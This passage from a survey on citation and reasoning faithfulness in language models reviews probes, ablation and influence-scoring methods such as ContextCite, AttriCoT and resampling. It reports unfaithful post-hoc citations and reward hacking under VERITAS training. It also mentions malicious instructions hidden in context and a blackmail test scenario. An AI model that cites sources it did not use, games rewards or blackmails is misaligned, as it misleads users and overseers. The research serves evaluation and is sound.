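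A perfect score would mean less here than it does for sources, because a node and the sentence it supports can share the same mistake. Shen and colleagues faced this problem with models that cite statements from their own memory, and they score support and truth separately. An entailment model decides whether the remembered statement supports the sentence. Another program then checks the facts in the statement, which counts as correct only if all of them are. They also use the models' confidence scores to calculate the expected calibration error:

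ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |cₘ − pₘ|

The formula groups the N statements by confidence. Group m contains nₘ statements, cₘ is the share of them that are correct, and pₘ is their average confidence. If a model's average confidence in a group were 0.8 but only 60% of the statements were correct, that group's gap would be 0.2.

Reasoning nodes don't usually have confidence scores, but a benchmark could separately score each link for support and each node for truth. For N2 (B costs $16,000 over ten years), a program could redo the sum from the figures in P2 and P3.

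To score support, researchers need traces in which people have marked which steps follow from which. ReasoningFlow, a dataset by Lee and colleagues, is a promising start. It sorts steps into eight types and the relations between them into 14. Its "infer" relation, which runs from a premise to a result, is the closest to support as defined here. In the heat pump example, it would connect N1 and N2 to N3. ReasoningFlow's own "support" relation instead connects two steps that reach the same claim independently. Its "restate" relation marks repetition, so a program could follow it from a repeated figure back to the original calculation.

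Four annotators tested the scheme on 31 traces about math, physics and chemistry, with two working separately on each trace. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.89 for the types of step and 0.92 for the relations. Both figures are high, but the annotators started from the same division of each trace into steps, so the figures do not measure agreement about where to divide it. People would probably also agree less about the personal dilemmas in Hippo's study than about a calculation.

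Lee and colleagues then had language models annotate 1,260 more traces. The best model scored 0.65 out of 1 for relations against the human annotations, on a measure that combines precision and recall. It scored 0.87 on 30 traces where the researchers corrected its output, but they could see its labels while doing so, just as the TREC assessors could see GPT-4o's. The small set that people annotated from scratch is therefore the safer standard.

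The larger set is still useful for deciding which nodes a benchmark should check for truth. In the reasoning models' traces, 79.6% of the wrong steps did not lead to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought. Another 6.0% led to a correct answer and 14.4% to an incorrect one. A benchmark that penalized every error in a trace would mark down many sound responses. It would make more sense to check the nodes that a linked sentence depends on.

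None of the benchmarks above directly scores links between response sentences and reasoning nodes. Lee and colleagues compare ReasoningFlow with five other ways of annotating traces, and all six describe relations within the trace. To extend ReasoningFlow to links like Hippo's, annotators could add each response sentence to the graph and mark every step it follows from. They would also need a label for sentences that follow from none of the nodes, such as S2 and S3, so that the benchmark could give a system credit for leaving them unlinked.

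## Testing whether a cited passage was used

A correct citation does not show that the model used the cited passage. Wallat and colleagues (2024) give the example of a question about the capital of Germany. The model may take "Berlin" from a document about the capital, or write it from memory and then cite that document. The reader sees the same sentence and citation either way, but the citation is faithful only if the answer came from the document.

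To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change something and run the model again. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) give two conditions for a faithful citation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of the study. First, if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either write something different or arrive at the statement another way, such as from memory. Second, if someone adds irrelevant text and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too. They tested only the second condition because they thought testing the first would require a better understanding of what happens inside the model.

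### Planting a few words

Their test, which Khan and Bhuyan later called a planting probe, has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words from a cited statement and append them to a passage that the model did not cite for it.
3. The model answers the same question again, with the altered passage in its context.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for that statement.

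The copied words are usually too short to express the whole claim. In one case, the model named Carl Weathers as the actor who played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films and cited two passages. When the researchers appended "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited that passage as well as the original two.

Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The questions came from Natural Questions (NQ), a collection of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. They kept only the cases in which the new answer repeated the original statement, because a different statement might need a different citation.

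| Passage that received the words | Cases | Statement repeated | Altered passage cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The researchers also checked whether the altered passages lacked the claim. In the 273 cases in the middle row, they gave the model only the altered passage. It reproduced the statement in 57 of them, compared with 111 when it had all the passages it originally cited. So most of the altered passages were probably not enough to produce the statement. But 111 is also less than half of 273, and a model that had memorized these answers should have repeated most of them whatever passages it was given, unless it declined to answer without evidence. At least some of the statements therefore seem to have depended on the passages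 in the context.

Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) applies the figure to "current attributed RAG systems". The experiment does not support so broad a claim, because the 57% is a share of contexts that the researchers had deliberately altered, for one model, and not of ordinary citations. Command R+ could also cite several passages for one statement, and it cited three of the five on average, so adding another was a small change. In the Carl Weathers case, the original two citations stayed in place, and nothing in the result suggests they were wrong.

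### Adding a control

Khan and Bhuyan published a stricter version of the probe in September 2026. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small model from the Heath Ledger example, and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation, so it could cite the altered passage only by dropping the original citation. They planted the sentence's longest run of four consecutive words, counted in characters. In the new answer, they found the sentence that shared the most words with the original one and checked its citation.

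They also added a control, which is the same context without the planted words:

attributable rate = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

P(cite | planted) is the share of claims for which the model cites the passage containing the planted words. P(cite | control) is the share for which it cites that passage in the control condition. The difference between the two is the effect of the planted words.

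For their main measure, Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited. The control rate is then zero by design, because deleting the words restores the original context, and the model always chose the most probable next token, so it would give its original answer again. When they planted the words in a passage from a different question, they had to measure the control rate. In this control, the model cited the passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

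The control made a large difference when the words went into a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The researchers had picked these passages because the answer cited them, so the control rate was 100% when they counted a citation anywhere in the answer. The model cited the altered passage 79% to 90% of the time, which made the attributable rate negative, between −10 and −21 percentage points. When they counted only citations attached to the claim in question, the attributable rate was 11 to 20 points, so post-rationalization was real but much less frequent than the raw 79% to 90%. Wallat and colleagues also counted only citations for the planted statement, so their 55% does not include citations made for other sentences.

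The next table gives the attributable rates for the main measure, in percent. The base model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the other three are search agents that different research groups trained from it. Reinforcement learning trains these agents to search, read and answer, mainly by rewarding final answers that match a reference.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
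| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

On the three sets based on Wikipedia, the base model's citation moved for 145 of 1,123 claims, or about one in eight. RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan could not tell which difference explains its lower rate. A rate measured on one set of questions should not be treated as a general property of a model.

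Training for correct answers did not make the citations noticeably steadier, which is unsurprising because an agent with the right answer gets its full answer reward whichever passage it cites. In the only statistically significant change, R-Search did worse than the base model on RAGTruth, with a rate 3.0 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). But the study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more. It would probably have detected a halving of the rate on NQ, but could easily have missed a smaller improvement. On RAGTruth, even a perfect agent could improve by only 2.9 points. Khan and Bhuyan also turned off the agents' own searching and gave every model the same five passages, so the agents might cite differently in normal use.

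### What a moved citation shows

When a citation moves to the planted words, the model's choice of citation evidently depends on surface wording. The model may still have used the passage it cited first. In the Heath Ledger example, it could have read the answer in the Ledger article on both runs, then matched its sentence to the wrong passage when adding the citation on the run with the planted words.

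This is plausible because a model's way of choosing citations can be partly separate from its way of finding answers. *How Do LLMs Cite?* examined this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using activation patching. The researchers ran the model twice on each question, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured how much each copy shifted the model's preference between opening a citation bracket and ending the sentence.

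Whether the model cited a document depended heavily on matching names. Given "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and a question about the capital of Uganda, the model in effect marked "Uganda" in the question as a name that also occurred in the document. The researchers expected the model's internal state at the answer, "Kampala", to affect the citation more if the citation depended on where the answer came from. They could also change the citations with almost no change to the answers. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations.

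However, they did not trace how the model found its answers, so they cannot say how much the two processes overlap. They also identified the components using one small model and one short document at a time. On questions with several documents, the same kind of adjustment raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

Khan and Bhuyan raise another objection to their own probe. The prompt tells the model to answer from the passages, and the altered passage does contain the planted words, so citing it could count as following instructions. The strength of this objection depends on which words the rule selects. "Heath Ledger plays the" is not a statement, so it cannot support a sentence. But if a model wrote "Heat pump B costs $10,000" and cited P2, the rule would select "pump B costs $10,000". If those words were appended to P3, the passage about the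 electricity price, P3 would support the sentence just as well as P2 does. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how many of their cases were like this.

An unchanged citation doesn't prove much either, because a model could answer from memory and then carefully choose the passage that best supports the answer. Planted fragments would not change that model's citations, but every one of them would be post-rationalized. So the probe's rate is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of unfaithful citations. It measures how easily irrelevant wording changes a citation. The fact that such wording can change a citation is still a good reason not to treat the citation as a record of where the answer came from.

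### Rewarding faithful reasoning

Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the probe to training and penalizing the model whenever a citation follows the planted words. That might well teach a model to choose citations by meaning, but not necessarily to use the passages it cites.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded the reasoning, using a training method called VERITAS. A search agent alternates between thinking, searching and reading results before it answers. The researchers checked whether each search followed from the thinking before it, whether the thinking after each search made proper use of the results, and whether the final answer appeared in the last block of thinking. The search agent Search-R1 usually made searches that followed from its thinking. But on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents, a language model judged that only 56%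 of its thinking made proper use of the search results.

They then retrained the same kind of agent with this reward:

R = 1.0 × (answer correct) + 0.05 × (thinking uses results) + 0.02 × (answer appears in thinking)

Across seven question sets, the average score for using the search results rose from 60.8% to 69.3%, and the score for answers that appeared in the thinking rose from 80.8% to 87.0%. The share of correct answers rose slightly, from 43.1% to 44.5%. The gains were uneven, and on one set the score for using results rose only from 34.9% to 35.6%.

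The timing of the reward mattered too. In a version that rewarded only correct answers and use of results, applying both rewards from the start gave a higher score for using results (76.6%) than gradually adding the reward for use after the first pass through the training data (69.7%). But it gave fewer correct answers (43.3% compared with 44.7%). Xu and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent learned to earn the reward without doing the task better.

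The same small judge model supplied both the training reward and the final score for using search results, so some of that gain may come from the agent learning to score well with this judge, though its judgments matched a human's on 91 of 100 examples. More fundamentally, the judge only compares texts, so an agent that restated a search result in its thinking but took the answer from memory could pass every check. VERITAS therefore makes the written reasoning agree better with the evidence, but doesn't establish that the evidence influenced the answer.

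### Removing the passage

A more direct test is to delete the cited passage and see whether the model would still write the same sentence. Researchers call this ablation. The test needs no new answer, because a program can calculate how probable the original sentence S is with and without the passage P:

effect of P = log p(S | all passages) − log p(S | all passages except P)

Suppose that deleting P3, the electricity price, lowers the probability of S1 (B costs about $1,000 less over ten years) from 0.40 to 0.02. The effect is log(0.40 / 0.02), or about 3.0, so P3 had a strong influence. If deleting a document about Germany lowered the probability of "Berlin" only from 0.98 to 0.97, the effect would be about 0.01. *The Deterministic Horizon* proposes subtracting the probabilities instead, which would give 0.38 and 0.01.

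Testing each passage this way, which researchers call leave-one-out, requires a separate calculation for every passage. It can also miss the influence of passages that contain the same information. If a fourth passage repeated the electricity price, deleting either copy would change little, so both would appear to have no influence.

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduces both problems by removing many pieces at once. It usually works with single sentences of the context, keeping or deleting each at random, and calculates the probability p of the original statement. After repeating this with different random selections, it fits a simple formula to the results:

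log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here d is the number of context sentences, and vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if it was deleted. The constant b is the baseline, and the weight wᵢ is sentence i's influence score. With two copies of the electricity price, about a quarter of the random selections would lack both, so each copy could get some credit.

The fitting procedure, LASSO, sets most weights to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it lets ContextCite work with few calculations. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, ContextCite needed only 32 calculations for a context of 98 sentences.

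Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the highest-ranked sentences and measuring how far the statement's probability fell. They had two small models answer questions and summarize news articles. With 32 calculations per statement, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative they tested, including the embedding similarity that many linking systems rely on. Scores based on attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token, came close to ContextCite for one model but did poorly for the other.

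Influence scores can also help check whether a statement is true. When the researchers gave a model only the sentences that had most influenced its answer, it judged the answer's correctness substantially better than when it had the whole context. In another test, they hid malicious instructions in the context, and ContextCite ranked them as the most influential text more than 95% of the time. A search for text that supports the answer could easily miss such instructions, because they need not support any of it.

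A large drop in probability after a passage is removed is strong evidence of influence, but a small drop is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the passage, or it may have used the passage and then relied on memory once it was removed. Wallat and colleagues' condition about altered information allows for this, since a model may reach the same statement another way. Ablation therefore shows whether the model needed a passage, which is a stricter requirement than having used it.

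Later methods try to avoid running so many calculations for every answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also predicts the effects of deleting sources, but learns to do so from attention weights. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, had the model propose up to ten sets of citations for each statement and scored each set with two deletions:

reward = log p(S | cited text only) − log p(S | everything except the cited text)

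The reward is high if the statement can be produced from the cited text alone but not from the rest of the context. For S1, citing only P3 would score worse than citing P1, P2 and P3, because the electricity price alone does not make S1 likely. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the citations that scored best.

On a benchmark of long documents, SelfCite raised the combined score for citation precision and recall from 73.8 to 79.1 by using both its training and its selection among candidates. ContextCite scored 64.3 with 32 calculations and 68.9 with 256. But GPT-4o judged whether the citations supported the sentences, so these scores do not show which method better identifies what the model used. SelfCite also started from a model that could already cite. Still, its gain suggests that citations chosen for their influence also tend to support their sentences better.

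Training alone, without selecting among candidates, achieved most of the improvement (77.9). The trained model can cite without any deletions when it answers, so the method takes much less compute to use. But the reader again relies on the model's own citation, and confirming that a particular passage mattered would still require deleting it.

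## Measuring how much a reasoning step influenced a sentence

Hippo makes its links by comparing finished texts, so the links cannot show influence. But a user can roughly test influence in Hippo by deleting a node and asking for a new response. In the heat pump example, suppose a user points at S1 (B costs about $1,000 less over ten years) and N3 (B is $1,000 cheaper) lights up. The user can delete N3, request a new response and see whether it still contains S1.

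### Deleting a node and trying again

Pang and colleagues let users delete nodes to control the response, not to check the links. One participant in their study deleted several nodes that were "just generic answers" and then described the response as "definitely shorter to my situation". The deletions may well have helped, but everyone in the study had also answered Hippo's questions, so we can't tell from this remark whether the deletions or the answers made the difference.

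A single new response is weak evidence because the program usually picks tokens partly at random. Suppose S1 appears in 80% of responses when N3 is present. If deleting N3 has no effect, one new response in five will still lack S1, and a user who sees one of these will wrongly conclude that N3 mattered. If deleting N3 cuts the rate to 40%, two new responses in five will still contain S1, and a user who sees one of these will wrongly conclude that N3 did nothing.

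Repeating the test helps, but it takes many runs. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, calculate that 50 runs per condition give an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 28 percentage points from a starting rate of 50%. Detecting a 10-point change takes about 392 runs per condition.

Even hundreds of runs would not solve the problem of redundant steps. Without N3, N1 and N2 still give the ten-year costs of both pumps, so the model can easily redo the subtraction while writing S1. The rate might hardly fall, even if the model copied the $1,000 from N3 the first time.

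Deleting N2 (B costs $16,000 over ten years) causes a different problem. The model used N2 to work out N3, but Hippo leaves N3 in place when the user deletes N2. The new response can still use N3, so the test measures only N2's direct contribution and leaves out its contribution through N3.

### How AttriCoT scores every step

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a systematic version of the deletion test. AttriCoT takes a finished trace and response, removes one piece, and calculates how probable the rest of the original text would have been without it. Because the method generates no new text, random variation between runs does not affect the result.

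The pieces, called *units*, cover the prompt and the response as well as the trace. In their experiments, Wei and colleagues cut traces and responses at blank lines, and prompts at sentences or line breaks. They merged neighboring pieces when a trace had more than 100. Developers can choose other units, such as Hippo's nodes and the sentences of a response. With those units, the heat pump example would have 11: the question, three source passages, four nodes and three response sentences.

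AttriCoT works in three steps:

1. It removes each unit in turn, which is the leave-one-out method, and runs each shortened text through the model.
2. For every trace or response unit that remains, it calculates the average log probability of the unit's tokens. If unit y has n tokens, the score is s(y) = (1/n) × [log p(y₁ | earlier text) + … + log p(yₙ | earlier text)].
3. It fits a linear model to the scores for each unit: s(y) ≈ c + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_m v_m.

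A score of 0 would mean the model was certain of every token, and lower scores mean the text was less likely. Averaging keeps long sentences from scoring low merely because they contain more tokens. The linear model follows ContextCite's formula, where c is the baseline, vᵢ indicates whether earlier unit i was present, and the weight wᵢ is that unit's influence on y. A positive weight means the unit made y more likely.

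AttriCoT scores every pair of an earlier and a later unit, so unlike ContextCite, it covers influence between reasoning steps as well as influence on the response. No node establishes S2 (B uses 1,000 kWh less a year), but AttriCoT could show that the model relied on P1 and P2 for it.

In the default version, the linear model gives the same result as simple subtraction. It has one weight for each removal, so the best fit sets each weight to the score with everything present minus the score without that unit. The linear model is useful only if the method also removes several units at once.

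AttriCoT needs a modest amount of compute. Each run of a shortened text through the model gives new scores for all the later units, so the number of runs grows with the number of units rather than the number of pairs. A trace and response with 100 units in total need about 100 runs to score 4,950 pairs. Running an existing text through a model is also much faster than generating a new one. But AttriCoT needs the raw trace and the probabilities that the model assigns to it, so it doesn't work with hosted models that return only a summary.

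### Why single removals miss redundant steps

AttriCoT avoids the random variation in the Hippo test, but redundancy remains a problem. The table shows invented scores for S1.

| Removed | Average log probability of S1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.4 | – |
| N2 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| N3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| N2 and N3 | −2.1 | 1.7 |

Removing N3 alone lowers the probability of a typical token in S1 from about 67% to 55%. Removing both N2 and N3 lowers it to about 12%. If either node remains, the model can still get the $1,000, by copying it from N3 or by subtracting N2 from N1. Removing one node at a time would therefore give the two nodes weights of only 0.1 and 0.2, and an interface that displayed only weights above 0.5 would not link S1 to either.

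Wei and colleagues also tested AttriCoT-2x, a version that adds an equal number of random pair removals. If it happened to remove N2 and N3 together, a linear model fitted to the four scores in the table would give N2 a weight of 0.8 and N3 a weight of 0.9. Those weights reflect the nodes' importance much better and add up to the full drop of 1.7. But the model still fits poorly, because it assumes that a unit contributes the same amount whatever else is present. It predicts a score of −0.95 without N3, well below the −0.6 in the table. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of linear equations.

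Randomly chosen pairs are also unlikely to include the right one. With 11 units there are 55 possible pairs, so 11 draws have a one-in-five chance of including the pair N2 and N3. With 100 units and 100 draws, the chance of including a given pair is about 2%. This may be why the extra removals barely improved the results. It might work better to remove a node together with the nodes that repeat it or lead to the same result. The relations marked in ReasoningFlow, such as "restate" and "infer", could help identify these groups.

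Averaging over tokens can also hide an important effect. Suppose that S1 has ten tokens and that removing a node affects only the token for the amount, lowering its probability from 90% to 10%. The log probability of that token falls by 2.2, but the average for the sentence falls by only 0.22. A small weight could therefore mean that a node slightly affected the wording, or that it supplied the only number in the sentence. An interface could show the largest drop for any token as well as the average, so that readers can tell these cases apart.

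### How AttriCoT compares with other methods

To test the scores, Wei and colleagues ranked the earlier units by their influence on a later one. They removed the highest-ranked unit, then the top two, and so on, up to 20% of the earlier units. After each removal, they measured how far the later unit's log probability had fallen. A graph of these drops is a *perturbation curve*, and a larger area under it means the ranking found units with more influence.

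The traces came from four open reasoning models answering five sets of questions. GSM8K and MATH500 contain math problems, GPQA-Diamond has advanced science questions, MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, and ZebraLogic has logic puzzles.

Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with a method from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), which also removes one piece at a time but measures the change in the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just that of the token the model wrote. They also prompted language models to read the numbered units and list the ones most important for generating a particular later unit. Hippo makes its links in a similar way, but bases them on support rather than importance for generation.

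The next table gives the areas for one of the four models, DS-Llama-8B. The last column shows the best result from any prompted model.

| Question set | AttriCoT | Thought Anchors | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 231 | 196 | 136 |
| MATH500 | 266 | 235 | 181 |
| MMLU-Pro | 254 | 223 | 166 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 167 | 149 | 119 |
| ZebraLogic | 277 | 274 | 211 |

AttriCoT had the larger area in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The exception was Qwen3-8B on ZebraLogic, where Thought Anchors scored 292.4 and AttriCoT 291.7, effectively a tie given standard errors of about 3. AttriCoT's lead on ZebraLogic was small for the other models.

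The test favors AttriCoT because it measures almost the same thing as the method does. AttriCoT ranks units by how much removing them lowers the log probability of a later unit, and the perturbation curve shows how much that log probability falls when several of them are removed. The Thought Anchors method measures changes in all the model's predictions, including changes that leave the original token just as likely. Its lower score may partly reflect this difference.

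The gap between AttriCoT and the prompted models is harder to dismiss. The largest prompted model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 96 on GSM8K without a worked example and reached 136 only with an example that Wei and colleagues had taken from AttriCoT's rankings. But they did not include a random ranking, so the results do not show how much better than chance the prompted models were. The areas are also averages over units in both the trace and the response, so AttriCoT may be more or less accurate for response sentences alone.

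### Letting the model write a different step

AttriCoT measures influence within one fixed text. *Resampling* instead has the model continue from an earlier point many times, so a change to one step can affect everything after it. If the model writes a different N2, it may also reach a different N3 and conclusion.

Bogdan and colleagues tested this with a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on ten hard math problems. They collected one correct and one incorrect solution to each. For every sentence in a trace, they generated 100 continuations starting just after the sentence, so that the original was kept, and 100 starting just before it, so that the model had to write a replacement. They then measured how much an earlier sentence i affected a later sentence j:

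influence of i on j = P(j appears | i kept) − P(j appears | i replaced)

The same sentence rarely appears word for word in two continuations, so they compared embeddings. They counted sentence j as present in a continuation if any sentence there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to it. They used the same threshold to discard replacements that meant much the same as the original, because these reveal little about what would happen without the original.

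In one problem, the model had to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. After the model calculated a difference of 89, it was 24 percentage points more likely to remark that this seemed large. That remark made it 32 points more likely to go through the steps again. Influence can also be negative, as when adding up the 4s made the model 22 points less likely to check the hundreds place later. A display of supporting text would omit this effect, because a sentence that makes a check less likely does not support the check.

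Another problem shows that a sentence can be decisive without containing a result. The model had to find how many binary digits it takes to write the base-16 number 66666. It first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20. In sentence 13, it set out to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which eventually gave the correct answer of 19. Accuracy in the continuations rose sharply at this sentence. A method that matches texts would probably link the answer "19 bits" to the later calculation, which contains the number, and not to the decision to attempt it.

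The results depend on embeddings, which can fail to distinguish a sentence from its opposite. When nearly all the replacements resemble the original, few continuations remain to compare, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become noisy with fewer than about ten.

Resampling also requires far more computation, too much for any interface to do while a reader waits. Their traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Generating 100 continuations from each sentence means around 14,400 continuations per trace, or roughly 30 million tokens if each one is about half as long as the full trace.

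Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with another version of their faster method, which blocks the model from drawing on a sentence directly. Across their 20 traces, the average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.20 (1 would mean identical rankings). For sentences fewer than five apart, it was 0.34. Some of the disagreement is expected because resampling includes indirect effects and random noise. With a correlation this low, two reasonable measures of influence could highlight different nodes for the same sentence, so an interface should show which one it used.

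### When the model writes the step again

Resampling does not always solve the problem of redundancy, because a model that replaces N3 with something else can still subtract the two costs a few lines later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models often repeat an idea after the sentence that first expressed it is replaced. They count how many times they have to replace a sentence before its content stays out of the trace, and call this the sentence's *resilience*. They then measure the sentence's effect using only continuations in which nothing similar appears later.

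Suppose S1 appears in 96% of continuations with N3 and in 90% of those with a different sentence in its place. The apparent effect of N3 is 6 percentage points. But if S1 appears in only 30% of the continuations that never calculate the difference, the effect of the calculation is 66 points. The lower figure measures how much S1 depended on the model writing N3 at that moment, and the higher one measures how much S1 depends on the calculation happening at all.

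Macar and colleagues saw this difference in decisions about whether to blackmail someone in a test scenario. By the simpler measure, all types of sentence were similarly important. When they excluded continuations that repeated the removed content, sentences that formed a plan were more important than other types.

Their results also suggest that editing the trace by hand is a poor way to test influence. They inserted sentences meant to discourage harmful actions, such as expressions of doubt, and compared handwritten sentences with those the model had generated itself at that point. The handwritten sentences had small and unstable effects on the final decision, while the model's own had much larger effects. The model often ignored or quickly overrode text that did not fit its reasoning.

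A Hippo user who rewrites a node and gets the same response may therefore underestimate how much such a step can matter. Deleting a node can also leave a reasoning trace that the model would not have written, in which later steps refer to missing content. A fairer test would have the model generate several replacements for the node and continue from each.

### Why reading the trace is a poor test of influence

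Measuring influence takes so much work that it would be convenient if a capable reader could recognize it from the text. Du and colleagues tested this directly. They define the importance of a reasoning step as its *advantage*, a term from reinforcement learning:

advantage = P(original answer | trace up to and including the step) − P(original answer | trace before the step)

They estimated each probability by generating 50 continuations and counting how many reached the same final answer as the original trace. If 26 of 50 continuations starting just before a step reach that answer, and 47 of 50 starting just after it do, the step's advantage is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

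In one competition geometry problem, the model wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". This led it to find a sign error, and the probability of its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%. Earlier in the same trace, the model had written "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", which did not change the probability. The later sentence is more specific, but a reader could not tell from either one whether there was an error.

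Fifty continuations are too few to judge a small change at a single step. Du and colleagues therefore assumed that the probability stays level between sudden jumps and pooled the continuations from neighboring steps. If the probability stays level for 25 steps, they can estimate it from 1,250 continuations. They called a step *consequential* if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

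To check the pooled method, they split the continuations into two halves. Of the steps the method picked out in one half, 97% to 99% held up in the other. When they compared each step only with the one before it, 10% to 36% held up. Testing steps one at a time with a few dozen runs will probably produce many false discoveries.

Du and colleagues then used language models as judges. Each judge was given the question, the reference answer, the full response and one step, and estimated the step's advantage. The traces came from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with its thinking mode off, and only about 2% of the steps were consequential. Du and colleagues scored each judge on how well it ranked these steps above the rest. Random guessing would score about 0.02, and the best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065.

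A perfect score of 1 was impossible because the measured advantages were uncertain. To find a realistic maximum, or *noise ceiling*, Du and colleagues ranked the steps using half of the continuations and scored this ranking against the other half. The result was about 0.6, roughly nine times the best judge's score, so the judge did better than chance but missed most of the measurable differences between steps.

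Training helped mainly on responses with incorrect answers. Language models that Du and colleagues trained to predict the measurements scored 0.28 to 0.30 on responses with a wrong final answer, about half of the ceiling, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on responses with a correct one. Of the 0.5% of steps the models ranked highest in correct responses, only 8% to 16% were consequential. Du and colleagues suggest that responses with wrong answers may have been easier to predict because the decisive step was often the one that stated the answer.

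A stronger judge might do better, since the untrained judges improved with size and none had more than 32 billion parameters. But the larger trained models were hardly better than the smaller ones, which suggests that a trace contains only part of the information needed to judge a step's importance. A step's importance depends on what the model would have written without it, which the trace does not show.

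Even a correct judgment of support should therefore not count as evidence of influence for links made by reading text, including those from Hippo's Link operator. An interface should not describe N3 as the reason for S1 without measuring N3's effect on S1. Wei and colleagues' comparison supports the same conclusion, using a different measure and covering subjects beyond math.

However, Du and colleagues measured effects on the final answer, not on individual sentences of a response. For S1, which states the main conclusion, the two effects may be almost the same. For S2, a step could strongly affect whether the model mentions electricity use without affecting which pump it recommends.

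### When a necessary step has no advantage

A step can have a low advantage even if the answer depends on it. After writing N1 and N2, a competent model would almost certainly subtract one from the other, so writing N3 changes the probability of the final answer very little.

Du and colleagues derive a formula that relates advantage to the effect of writing any other step instead:

effect compared with other steps = advantage / (1 − q)

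Here q is the probability that the model writes this particular step. Suppose the model writes N3 in 95% of continuations and N3's advantage is only 0.02. N3's effect compared with the other steps the model might have written is 0.02 / (1 − 0.95) = 0.4. The advantage is small because the "before" probability already includes the 95% of cases in which the model goes on to write N3.

This explains why Thought Anchors and the advantage measure can give different results for a step without either being wrong. Thought Anchors compares a sentence with replacements that have a different meaning, so it estimates what would happen if the model took a different step. Advantage measures whether anything changed when the model wrote the step, which makes it better for finding the turning point in a long solution. A reader who points at S1 more likely wants to know what the sentence depends on, and a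 comparison with different steps is better for that.

That comparison is hard to make for predictable steps. If the model writes N3 in 95 of 100 continuations, there are only five without it to compare against. Du and colleagues did not test the formula on real traces, partly because it is hard to decide when two differently worded steps are the same.

### Interfaces that display measured influence

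Bogdan and colleagues released an open-source interface that shows a trace as a graph based on their resampling results. Larger nodes stand for sentences with more influence, and dashed gray lines connect sentences that affect each other. Users can hover over a node to inspect it and compare the alternative continuations.

Those continuations would be particularly useful for linking a response to its reasoning. A reader who pointed at S1 could read what the model wrote when it took another course at N2 and see how often it still recommended pump B. That is easier to understand than a score, and it would expose mistakes in the embedding comparison, such as counting "more" as "less". But someone has to generate the continuations in advance, so the method is better suited to studying selected examples than to everyday questions.

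Chang (2026), in *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)*, describes a faster method that also comes with an interface. DRTC keeps the trace fixed and cuts it into chunks of 16 tokens. It then looks for eight *pivots*, places where the model was unsure of the next token or where its predictions shifted. At each pivot, DRTC blocks the model from drawing directly on one earlier chunk and measures how its predictions change. Each chunk gets a score:

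score of chunk i = Σ uₖ × wₖᵢ × dₖᵢ

The sum runs over the pivots. The weight uₖ is larger for pivots with more uncertainty or a bigger shift, and wₖᵢ is larger if blocking the chunk weakened the model's top choice there. The last term, dₖᵢ, measures whether the chunk moved the predictions in the direction they took between the first pivot and the last. The score is positive if the chunk pushed the model in that direction and negative if it pushed the other way.

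This direction is hard to interpret because the likely next tokens at two distant points differ for many reasons unrelated to the argument, including grammar. Chang provides some evidence that the scores identify important text. On a subset of examples with stable results, distorting the highest-scoring chunks lowered the probability of the correct answer more than distorting random chunks from similar positions. Chang leaves a direct comparison with resampling to future work.

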